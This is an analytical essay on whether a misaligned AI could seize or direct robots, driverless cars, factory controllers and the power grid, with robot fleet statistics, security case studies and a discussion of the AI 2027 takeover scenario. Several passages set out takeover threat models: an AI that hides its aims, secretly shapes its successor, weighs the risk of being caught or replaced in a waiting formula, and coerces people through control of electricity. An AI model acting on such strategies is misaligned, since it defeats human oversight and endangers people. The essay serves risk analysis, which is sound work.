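Some readers of Understanding AI wanted to keep computers dependent on people for maintenance. In an earlier essay, Lee had written that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader proposed banning robots dexterous enough to do such work. Another thought it would be enough to require an operator on site, who might control up to ten repair robots, and to forbid control over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors could spot skilful hands more easily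 than a hidden wireless connection, but admitted that a ban would have a huge economic cost. Lee preferred to prevent AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. A ban on dexterous robots alone would do little to stop an AI that could get people to do the repairs.

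## The view that human workers or newly built robots matter more

An AI that could get people to do its repairs could also get them to do other work, so it might have little use for captured robots. It might not need to seize anything, because it could direct human workers, wait for companies and governments to build robots and put it in charge of them, or develop technology that made robots unnecessary.

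### AI-directed human labour

Forethought expects people to do most of the physical work in the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots can build more robots. AI would plan the work for them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. The AI could use the same data to improve whole factories, and could coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project by changing the plan as they worked.

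Forethought roughly estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, based on three factors:

| Factor | Gain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People whose office work is no longer useful move to physical jobs |

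Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The middle factor is probably the most generous, because top firms may also have better machines and locations, which advice can't provide. The last factor requires a large part of the workforce to change jobs, which an AI would struggle to arrange in secret, and without that factor the gain would be about sixfold. Tenfold output would also need far more materials and equipment. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note.

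Even a much smaller gain could come quickly, because the workers already exist and only the software would need to improve. Forethought thinks the pace would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapted. A stock of robots that doubled every year would start from a much smaller base and take more than three years to grow tenfold. The gain from directing people would happen only once, though, because there is a limit to how efficiently anyone can work, while the number of robots could keep growing.

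People also do well on two of the factors from the first section, because most can learn a new job and they keep themselves in working order. The share an AI could command is doubtful, since workers can refuse, strike or call the police.

### How many people an AI would need

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, work out how many of the people involved could die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

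An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would need something close to a functioning economy to feed, house and pay them. Cotra argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a few people it had coerced or on willing defectors. It would no longer need society at large to cooperate, or even to be unaware of what it was doing.

Lee agrees that, if people were willing, an AI could run a society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he doesn't believe a few thousand workers would be enough, because the tasks robots couldn't do are so scattered that an AI could not gather all the workers it needed in one area. He doesn't know whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of them.

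Nobody has done the count, so both positions are guesses. Lee's point about scattered work is a strong objection to a takeover that relies on forced labour. An AI might be able to guard a thousand people in one compound, but not ten million in a hundred countries. The objection is weaker against an AI that pays its workers, since mining companies already staff remote mines.

Cotra's figure of thousands of human workers also assumes that millions of robots do the rest of the work. A small human workforce would therefore make robots more important, and the AI would still have to obtain them. People could replace the robots only in very large numbers, and the AI would then have to keep most of those people content or unaware of what they were working for.

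### Robots built with consent

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI might get both the workers and the robots without taking either by force. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company's AI, Agent-5, is secretly misaligned. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it builds influence through useful advice and ordinary lobbying.

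In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and China's AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones in which AI plans production and the authorities waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for the high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, though most of the new manufacturing capacity goes towards building more capacity.

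The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs. People know that the machines could overpower them, but their trust grows with every week that nothing bad happens. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030 to kill almost everyone.

The AI's final betrayal still counts as commandeering, but by then it has designed the machines, directed their construction and run them for years with permission. The robots in use before 2028 hardly matter to the outcome.

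Planned Obsolescence describes a similar outcome that doesn't require a plot. Cotra expects that AI will eventually produce chips, power plants and robots better without people than with them. She writes that by then every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, and its record so far is mixed. Its authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The group has since become more worried. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario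 predicted it would five months from now. They expect AI in 2027 to be good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on its human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

These checks are mostly about software. They give little evidence on whether investors would fund the zones, whether factories could reach a million robots a month within a year, or whether generals would hand over control.

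### Buterin's objection and the robot army

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario's ending gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Such defences would not guarantee people a clean victory, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

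Buterin's defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
- The leading AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare.

The second condition bears directly on commandeering. Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders, because developers will be able to find bugs with AI before they release their software. His evidence includes a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin support. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic. If he is right, breaking into other people's robots would become harder as AI improved. Like most of RAND's remedies, though, better code would not stop an AI that already had permission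 to run the robots.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that such defences might prevent a sudden, total victory and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he doesn't think the defences would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even with an unhackable power grid, he argues, France would have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies.

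In the comments on that post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden notes that Buterin's first condition may already answer this, since a government might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system controlled all of its forces. Finnveden still worries that the AIs could all be misaligned and might agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, asks why they would make that deal when any one of them could expose the rest and bargain with people. People could back their promises with laws and courts, whereas an AI planning an illegal takeover would struggle to prove it could be trusted. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, and thinks very capable AIs could make it impossible for people to judge which of them was telling the truth.

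Kokotajlo expects the United States to reject the safer arrangement of divided control, because it would slow the country down in its race with China and because its leaders would by then have decided that their AI was trustworthy. He may be right, but the robot army would then decide the outcome only if governments first put it under one AI, or under several that cooperate. Governments would also have some time to reconsider. Davidson argues that because robots and other physical infrastructure take years to roll out, a rival AI six months behind the leader could still help with defence.

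### Very small self-replicating machines

A sufficiently advanced AI might not need ordinary robots. Forethought describes a later stage of industrial growth in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can generally be built faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can take in material faster. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. Forethought uses such figures as a rough guide to how fast self-replicating machines could eventually multiply.

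The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that tiny machines, unlike an ordinary robot industry, might spread within weeks, stay hidden and need no human help.

The main objection is that somebody has to develop them first, which would take laboratories, equipment and many experiments. Thinking faster does not make every experiment run faster, and Forethought accepts that some technologies may have to wait until an industrial explosion has produced the infrastructure for testing them. The forum post suggests that people could block this route by closing the laboratories that make DNA to order. It also notes that many people consider both this technology and superintelligence unlikely, which makes a scenario that needs both less likely still. Until the machines worked, an AI would depend on human technicians or ordinary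 robots to run its experiments.

### When an AI would still seize machines

An AI with a willing human workforce would gain little by seizing robots and would risk alarming its workers. But if people discovered its aims, millions of workers could walk out within a day. Captured machines might then keep some essential jobs going, if they were able to do them. An AI that foresaw this would presumably want control of those machines before anyone became suspicious.

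An AI that expects people to build robots for it has to weigh the benefit of waiting against the risk. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it survives to act later, and *r* the chance that people catch or replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait whenever (1 − *r*) × *q* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 90%, for example, it should wait unless *r* is above about 78%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how much risk of being caught or replaced an AI might accept if a large robot industry were on the way.

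In AI 2027, a misaligned AI avoids being replaced by a system with different goals by secretly designing its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. An AI that couldn't do this might have good reason to seize what it could immediately if it faced shutdown or a rival was about to overtake it. A less capable AI might too, if it doubted its position would ever improve.

An AI close to developing tiny self-replicating machines would have the least reason to seize robots. It might want a few to keep a laboratory and its power supply running if the staff left, but a large fleet of delivery vehicles would not help it run experiments.

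Commandeering existing machines therefore looks most attractive to an AI that is short of time, but that AI would also have the poorest selection. If it had to act in 2027, it would be limited to roughly the driverless cars, drones and factory arms that exist now. Even on the timetable in *AI 2027*, the special economic zones do not produce a million robots a month until the end of 2028.

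## How many machines there are and how fast the number grows

An AI that had to act at short notice could seize only the machines already in use. Industrial robots are the best-counted group, and about 5 million were in use at the end of 2025. Each is a programmable arm or similar machine that does production work, usually from a fixed spot inside a guarded cell. Machines that can travel on public roads or work in places built for people are much rarer. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has about 4,000 cars, and suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025.

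### Stocks and sales

The relevant figure for commandeering is the operational stock, the number of machines in working use at a given date. Trade figures often give yearly sales instead. For a machine that lasts many years, yearly sales are much smaller than the stock, so adding sales figures to stock figures gives a nearly meaningless total.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collects data from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots. It still describes its year-end count of robots in use as an estimate, presumably because suppliers know how many robots they have sold but not how many their customers have scrapped.

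IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports that the stock of factory robots grew by 9% in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 robots. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, put the stock a year earlier at 4,663,773. Growth of 9% would have added about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 robots must have left the stock during the year, and about three in ten new robots in effect replaced old ones.

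Figures for service robots, which do useful work other than manufacturing, are less complete. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) republishes an IFR release, which puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Households bought 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for domestic use. These numbers cover 238 suppliers, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so true sales are probably higher. The sample also changes each year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one report with another.

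Amazon had deployed a million warehouse robots by mid-2025, more than those suppliers would sell for transport and logistics in eight years. Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots* calls the company the world's largest operator of mobile robots. Amazon builds many of its own robots, so IFR's sales figures may not include them.

For driverless taxis, the latest fleet figure comes from DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

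| Machines | Number | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | Estimated stock, end of 2025 | IFR |
| Amazon warehouse robots | 1 million | Robots deployed by mid-2025 | Quartz |
| Waymo driverless taxis | 4,000 | Fleet in October 2026 | DiMauro |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Sales in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | Sales in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz |
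| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | Sales in 2025 | LiveNews.co.nz |

The table leaves out delivery drones, sidewalk robots, driverless lorries and the driverless taxis that Baidu, Pony.ai and others run in China. Even if there were 100,000 of these machines, they would equal only 2% of the number of industrial robots. They would matter much more to an AI trying to block roads, since 100,000 is 25 times the size of Waymo's fleet.

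The figure for humanoids is also incomplete. It covers only models taller than 140 cm that suppliers intend for commercial and professional work, not for research or entertainment. Many humanoids in use still need a remote human operator.

### Countries and owners

China has by far the most industrial robots. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counts 2,027,000 there at the end of 2024. The American stock at the same date was 393,700, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). Müller gives these shares of the world total:

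| Country | Share of industrial robots, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | 43.5% |
| Japan | 9.7% |
| United States | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 8.4% |
| Germany | 6.0% |

An AI that controlled every industrial robot in the United States would have only about a twelfth of the world's stock. China's share is probably still rising, because its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of all those installed worldwide. American factories installed almost 38,500, and Japanese factories about 36,200.

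The robots are also concentrated in a few industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, which together made up 72% of the country's new robots. All three industries make things that a self-sufficient AI would need, though a robot in an electronics plant may only do a narrow task, such as putting cases on phones.

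In 2025, China installed 195,000 industrial robots from Chinese suppliers, about a third of all industrial robots installed worldwide that year. A hidden flaw in robots from several of these suppliers could therefore affect a large share of the newest robots. It would affect a much smaller share of older ones, because foreign suppliers outsold Chinese suppliers in China until 2024.

Factory robots belong to many companies, whereas ownership of mobile robots is more concentrated. Amazon has a million robots in more than 300 facilities, an average of about 3,000 per site. Many users of transport and logistics robots in the United States rent them, and the IFR release describes this as the dominant business model there. One supplier can therefore own robots used by many customers, so there are fewer owners than customers.

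Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passes on a Bloomberg breakdown from September 2026 that adds up to at least 3,800 cars:

| Area | Cars | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
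| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |

Nashville and Dallas had about 100 Waymo cars each, and the other cities had fewer. Los Angeles had the densest fleet, at seven or eight cars per square mile, which might be enough to obstruct important junctions for a while. Most of the United States had no Waymo cars.

### Compared with workers and ordinary vehicles

Factory workers still far outnumber industrial robots. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives a world average of 132 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The United States has 307 per 10,000.

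These ratios depend heavily on how accurately governments count workers. Müller had put China at 567 robots per 10,000 employees, ahead of Germany and Japan. IFR then used updated Chinese labour statistics and revised the figure to 166, which moved China down to 22nd in the world. The world average fell from 177 to 132. Both figures fell because China had far more factory workers than earlier statistics showed. Chinese manufacturing therefore relies on people much more than one might expect from its 2 million robots.

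Amazon is an exception, with roughly five robots for every six warehouse workers. It has about 1 million robots and 1.2 million warehouse staff, according to GeekWire's *Amazon’s robot workforce hits 1 million*. The company says robots have created new jobs in maintenance and technical operations, so a high ratio of robots to people is not evidence that a warehouse could run without people.

Driverless taxis are a tiny share of the vehicles in the United States. The country has more than 280 million registered motor vehicles, and Waymo operates about one in 70,000 of them. Even a fleet of 20,000 would be one in 14,000. An AI could not move goods across the country with these cars.

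### Growth so far

If a stock grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 9% a year, that is about eight years. The doubling times below assume that each growth rate continues, which it may not.

| Machines | Measure | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, world | Stock, 2025 | 9% | 8 years |
| Industrial robots, United States | Stock, 2024 | 3% | 23 years |
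| Industrial robots, China | Stock, 2021 to 2024 | About 26% | 3 years |
| Professional service robots | Sales, 2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Consumer robots | Sales, 2025 | 37% | 2.2 years |

China's three-year doubling is the fastest measured growth of a large industrial stock in the table, but growth has probably slowed since. Even if Chinese factories scrapped no robots in 2025, the 354,000 they installed would have raised the stock by only about 17%, a rate at which it would double in a little over four years. Xinhua reports that IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

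World growth looks steady too. IFR says the stock has more than doubled in seven years, an average of at least 10% a year, which is slightly faster than in 2025. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If annual installations rise steadily between those years and nobody scraps any robots, the stock will reach about 7.9 million at the end of 2029. With scrapping at the recent rate, it would be closer to 7 million.

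An AI deciding whether to wait would therefore gain little from the growth in factory robots, since five more years at 9% would give it about 54% more. The previous section's estimate of the risk it might accept by waiting depends on much faster growth or a great improvement in what each robot can do.

The growth rates for service robots are harder to interpret because they describe sales rather than the stock of robots in use. When a product is new, its stock can grow much faster than its sales. Suppose a company sells 100 robots in its first year and 124 in its second. Sales have grown by 24%, but the stock has grown by 124%, from 100 to 224. Once a product has been on sale for longer than a typical unit lasts, the two rates move closer together. Humanoid robots are still new, so their stock may be growing very quickly even though the total remains small.

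### Waymo's plan and its record

DiMauro reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October 2026. To grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in about 14 months, the fleet would have to double about every six months.

Waymo wants to reach 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). To do that, it would have to double the fleet it had in service in October in about ten weeks. Growth would then slow to an average of 1,000 cars a month in 2027. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and they are targets, which companies often miss.

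Waymo's driverless rides in California have grown more slowly. The company gave 1.53 million in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that rate, rides would double in about 20 months. But they fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, after Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

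Rides may be the wrong measure here, because the cars, not the passengers, would be useful to an AI. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. This suggests that driving capacity doubles in a little over a year, about half as fast as the plan requires. But miles are an imperfect guide to the number of cars, since a company can drive the same cars further.

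Waymo's cars drove much of the extra distance without a rider, and the share of such miles rose from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet has grown faster than demand and that Waymo is preparing for service in new areas. Waymo has a commercial reason to expand more slowly if demand is lagging, but empty miles driven to prepare for new areas are a sign that the expansion has begun.

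Even if Waymo meets its target, it will add only 16,000 cars, fewer than the number of industrial robots that the world's factories install in ten days. The cars would matter mainly because they can move around cities, which factory robots can't.

### Extrapolating from humanoids

Cotra and Lee debate whether to extrapolate from the small number of humanoid robots that exist. Cotra asks Lee to imagine robots with bodies that everyone agrees are as sophisticated as human ones, and whose production doubles every year from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. She asks whether it would then be right to extend the trend to the number a self-sufficient AI would need. She thinks they disagree about extrapolating because they disagree about whether existing humanoids count, and so about whether the trend has started.

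Lee accepts that once manufacturing starts to scale up, costs fall fairly predictably with each doubling of production. But he thinks repairs could still hold the robots back, and that it is hard to predict when they will become reliable enough. He compares this to Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Their positions on scale are closer than they seem. If sales of full-size humanoids doubled every year from 7,000 in 2025, cumulative sales would pass 100 million in 2038 and a billion in 2042, 13 and 17 years later. Lee estimates that getting from a working prototype to those numbers would take 10 to 20 years. They disagree about whether today's humanoids are that prototype. If they are, yearly doubling fits Lee's range, but if a working prototype needs better hands than any current robot has, the 10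 to 20 years have not begun.

In *AI 2027*, special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Suppliers installed or sold about 850,000 industrial and professional service robots in all of 2025, so output would have to double about every 11 months to reach that rate. If the zones made only full-size humanoids, humanoid output would have to double about every four months. Neither growth rate is impossible for a new product backed by trillions of dollars, but installations of industrial robots grew by only 11% in 2025, and sales of professional service robots by 24%.

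### Starship's sidewalk robots

Lee expects slow growth mainly because an earlier robot that worked well spread more slowly than he had predicted. About six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots made by a company called Starship at George Mason University in Virginia. Each is a box on wheels that carries lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and worked well, and Lee wrote an article suggesting that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has since become much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere.

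Lee can't say exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. His best guess is that engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the business made too little money to grow quickly. He expects driverless taxis to take years to spread for similar reasons, since Waymo's technology works but the company still needs factories and regulatory approval.

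One company is weak evidence for a general rule, and Amazon's robots are a counterexample. Many of them also do the simple job of carrying goods on wheels. But Amazon uses them in its own buildings, where it can arrange the floors and the work around them and keep maintenance staff nearby. It also handles enough parcels to make the robots worth their cost. The comparison suggests that simple mobile robots spread faster in places that one owner controls than in public.

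Better AI could also make robots profitable in public places, since the same machine might do more work with less supervision. If Cotra is right that software is the main limit, a product that has sold slowly for years could start selling quickly once its software improved.

### What a unit count leaves out

A floor cleaner counts as one robot, and so does a welding arm, a humanoid or one of Amazon's Titan carriers, which can lift 2,500 pounds. More than 99% of the service robots sold in 2025 were consumer machines. That total can rise by millions in a year without giving an AI any more ability to repair a power line or defend a building.

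Amazon's fleet shows that an average can mislead. Amazon has said it has more than 1,000 Robin arms, which pick up and sort packages. If the number is still close to that, about one in a thousand of its robots is a Robin. An AI that needed machines to handle objects would get very few from this fleet, though it could get a great many that move shelves.

A count of machines also doesn't show how much each one is used. Waymo's California cars drove about 360,000 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026. That averages about 170 miles for each of the roughly 2,100 cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, several times what a typical private car covers. Replacing one robotaxi's daily mileage would therefore take several private cars, although a single parked private car can block a road as well as a robotaxi can.

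The number of machines a misaligned AI could use depends on the job. To obstruct traffic, it could start with a few thousand driverless taxis, plus any lorries and delivery robots it could reach. To keep a factory running, it could start with the robots in that factory, but not most of the other 5 million industrial robots, which are fixed in place in other buildings. For unfamiliar work in places built for people, it would start with whichever of the few thousand humanoids were in working order.

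## Who can command the machines, from vehicle fleets to the power grid

How many of these machines an AI could command depends on who sends them instructions. Amazon controls about 2.5 times as many warehouse robots as there are industrial robots in all American factories. An AI that gained deep enough access to Amazon's systems might command more robots than one that broke into every factory in the United States.

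### Central and scattered control

| Machines | Usual source of instructions | What one break-in might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | The company that runs the fleet | The whole fleet |
| Warehouse robots | The site's management software | One site, or more if the owner runs several from one system |
| Factory robots | Separate controllers, often from several makers | One production line or plant |
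| Consumer robots | An app that works through the maker's servers | All of that maker's connected robots |

A robotaxi steers and brakes with its own computer, but the company assigns its trips and sends it new driving software. When Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because of how they behaved near stopped school buses, the remedy was a software update. Waymo's planned expansion would increase the number of cars an intruder could seize fivefold, without necessarily making the break-in harder. A company can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few cars first and by building cars that accept only software with a valid digital signature. An intruder would then need control of the release process, which the company can guard more closely than its booking system.

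In an automated warehouse, one management system typically tracks the stock and gives each robot its next job. Moving shelves to the wrong places would take no new software, because the system already directs where robots move them.

Factories are much more varied. A plant may have robot arms from one maker, conveyors from another and controllers that engineers installed over a span of twenty years. Engineers often program an arm at the machine with a handheld unit, and many production cells have no outside connection. An AI that had broken into one plant might have to start almost from scratch at the next. This protection is weakening as plants become less isolated.

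One maker's servers can reach consumer robots in a very large number of homes. Most of those robots are vacuum cleaners and similar devices, which an intruder could use to spy on people but for little else.

Different makers may also share a supplier, so a list of brands can make control look more scattered than it is. Experts found flaws in a Chinese software update platform whose clients include the bus maker Yutong, according to *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* by Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area. The platform's provider has since fixed the flaws.

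The warning by Vermeer and colleagues about a single software update is therefore realistic for one fleet or brand. To reach millions of robots of many kinds, an attacker would need to compromise a supplier that most of the makers shared or carry out many separate break-ins.

### Stopping, disturbing and directing

Commanding a machine can mean stopping it, disturbing it so that it works badly or at the wrong moment, or directing it. Directing a machine means getting it to do a chosen job properly and keep doing it.

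Directing machines is usually much harder than stopping them. Suppose a production line has 20 machines in a row and an intruder has a 90% chance of gaining control of each, independently of the others. The intruder is almost certain to control at least one, which is enough to stop the line. Running the line requires control of all 20, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The intruder would also have to know the process and keep the line supplied with materials.

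An owner can stop an intruder from directing a machine by unplugging its network cable, unless the machine has a capable AI on board. But a machine that the intruder has already disabled can stay disabled until someone repairs it.

Machines sometimes stop in large numbers without any attack. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled in the streets, and the company suspended its service. The cars' software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the blackout created a backlog of these requests.

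### The Norwegian bus tests

The best public test of a maker's power over its vehicles took place in 2025, inside a Norwegian mountain where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter examined a new electric bus from Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, and ScandAsia reports that any change to its software required a physical connection.

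The maker of the Yutong bus could send it updates and run diagnostics over a mobile connection. This connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop or disable the bus. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

Yutong disputes the finding, and in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* it calls remote control technically impossible. The company says it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as remote control, because Ruter described a way to stop the bus but did not report a way to drive it. Yutong's approval procedure is only partly reassuring, because someone who broke into the company's systems might be able to get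 around it.

About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVMagz. Stopping them all would strand many passengers, but it would not let an AI use the buses to do work.

Ruter found the weakness fairly easy to contain. The bus's systems were only loosely integrated, and a single connection linked its critical functions to the outside world, so engineers could cut that connection or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect them. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter would also set stricter security requirements for the buses it buys. Ruter's experts compared the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car and warned that the risk would grow as buses gained driver assistance and autonomy. Software would control the steering and brakes on a driverless bus, so anyone with remote access, who can now only stop a bus, could eventually drive it.

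### Security flaws in walking robots

Some robots already take detailed commands remotely, so the difference in difficulty between stopping them and directing them is much smaller than for machines that don't. Anyone who took over the connection to a remotely operated humanoid could move its arms and legs with the controls its maker provided.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. They found that it sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. They also ran an AI security agent on the robot, and it progressed from gathering information to preparing an attack on other systems, such as the maker's cloud service. An AI could therefore use a captured humanoid as a computer inside somebody's building, even if the robot never picked anything up. The researchers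 considered the G1's security design more mature than any other they had seen in a commercial robot.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on remotely operated four-legged robots, reports that security differs greatly between makers. It describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted security benchmark and says that Unitree's robots have had serious flaws affecting the entire fleet. Unitree's humanoid and four-legged models share some built-in software and cloud systems, so a flaw in one product may exist in another. The survey advises measuring what a robot sends, and to whom, before drawing firm conclusions about surveillance.

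These studies are good evidence that an intruder could break into some humanoid robots, perhaps many at once. They do not test whether the intruder could then make the robots do useful physical work.

### Attacks on industrial controllers

Factories, water plants and power stations run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch motors and valves. In April 2026 US agencies warned of attacks on PLCs that their owners had left exposed to the internet. Tom's Hardware, which attributes the attacks to Iranian hackers, reports that the agencies described "malicious interactions" with the devices. Such attacks disturb a process without running it for any productive purpose.

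In a second warning in August, the NSA (2026), an American intelligence agency, and its partners said that attackers were targeting Siemens PLCs in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The targets included manufacturing, energy and water. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction (*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*). So AI is already helping people find and probe industrial equipment, but in neither case did anyone use a captured plant to make something.

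### What grid control systems can do

The electricity grid may look like the most valuable civilian system to seize, because almost every other machine depends on it. Its wires store hardly any energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Control systems help operators balance the two by sending power stations instructions to produce more or less. Operators also use them to switch equipment on and off and to route power around faults and overloaded lines.

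Controlling the grid does not create generating capacity. Suppose a region's power stations can produce at most 10,000 megawatts and an AI needs 200 megawatts for a data centre. The AI could cut off other customers to keep the data centre supplied during a shortage, and it could start up idle stations. But it could not get more than 10,000 megawatts from the region's stations, and it could not repair a fallen line or deliver fuel by sending commands to the grid.

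Control over who gets electricity would still be a powerful means of coercion, since an AI could threaten to black out a city.

Control of the grid is divided as well. PJM, an American grid operator, balances electricity for about 67 million people, but separate companies run the power stations and lines. An AI in PJM's control room could send those companies false instructions over a huge area, but it would also need access to their systems to operate the switches itself.

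### How Ukraine restored its power

In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect lines. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers had also damaged some of the remote-control equipment, so the companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but operators had to work with reduced automation for much longer.

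A year later, hackers attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with software that could open breakers automatically. The city lost about a fifth of the electricity it was using that night. Staff switched to manual control and restored the supply in a little over an hour.

In both cases the hackers cut the power but never ran the grid for their own purposes. Power returned quickly because the breakers could be operated by hand and crews knew how to do it. An attacker who damaged large transformers could cause far longer blackouts, but that would not help an AI that needed electricity.

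### How well AI can break into networks

Scattered control protects machines partly because breaking into each network takes skilled work, which AI could make easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

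The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. Earlier ranges had a weak route that the designers had planted, but this one had none. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

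| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

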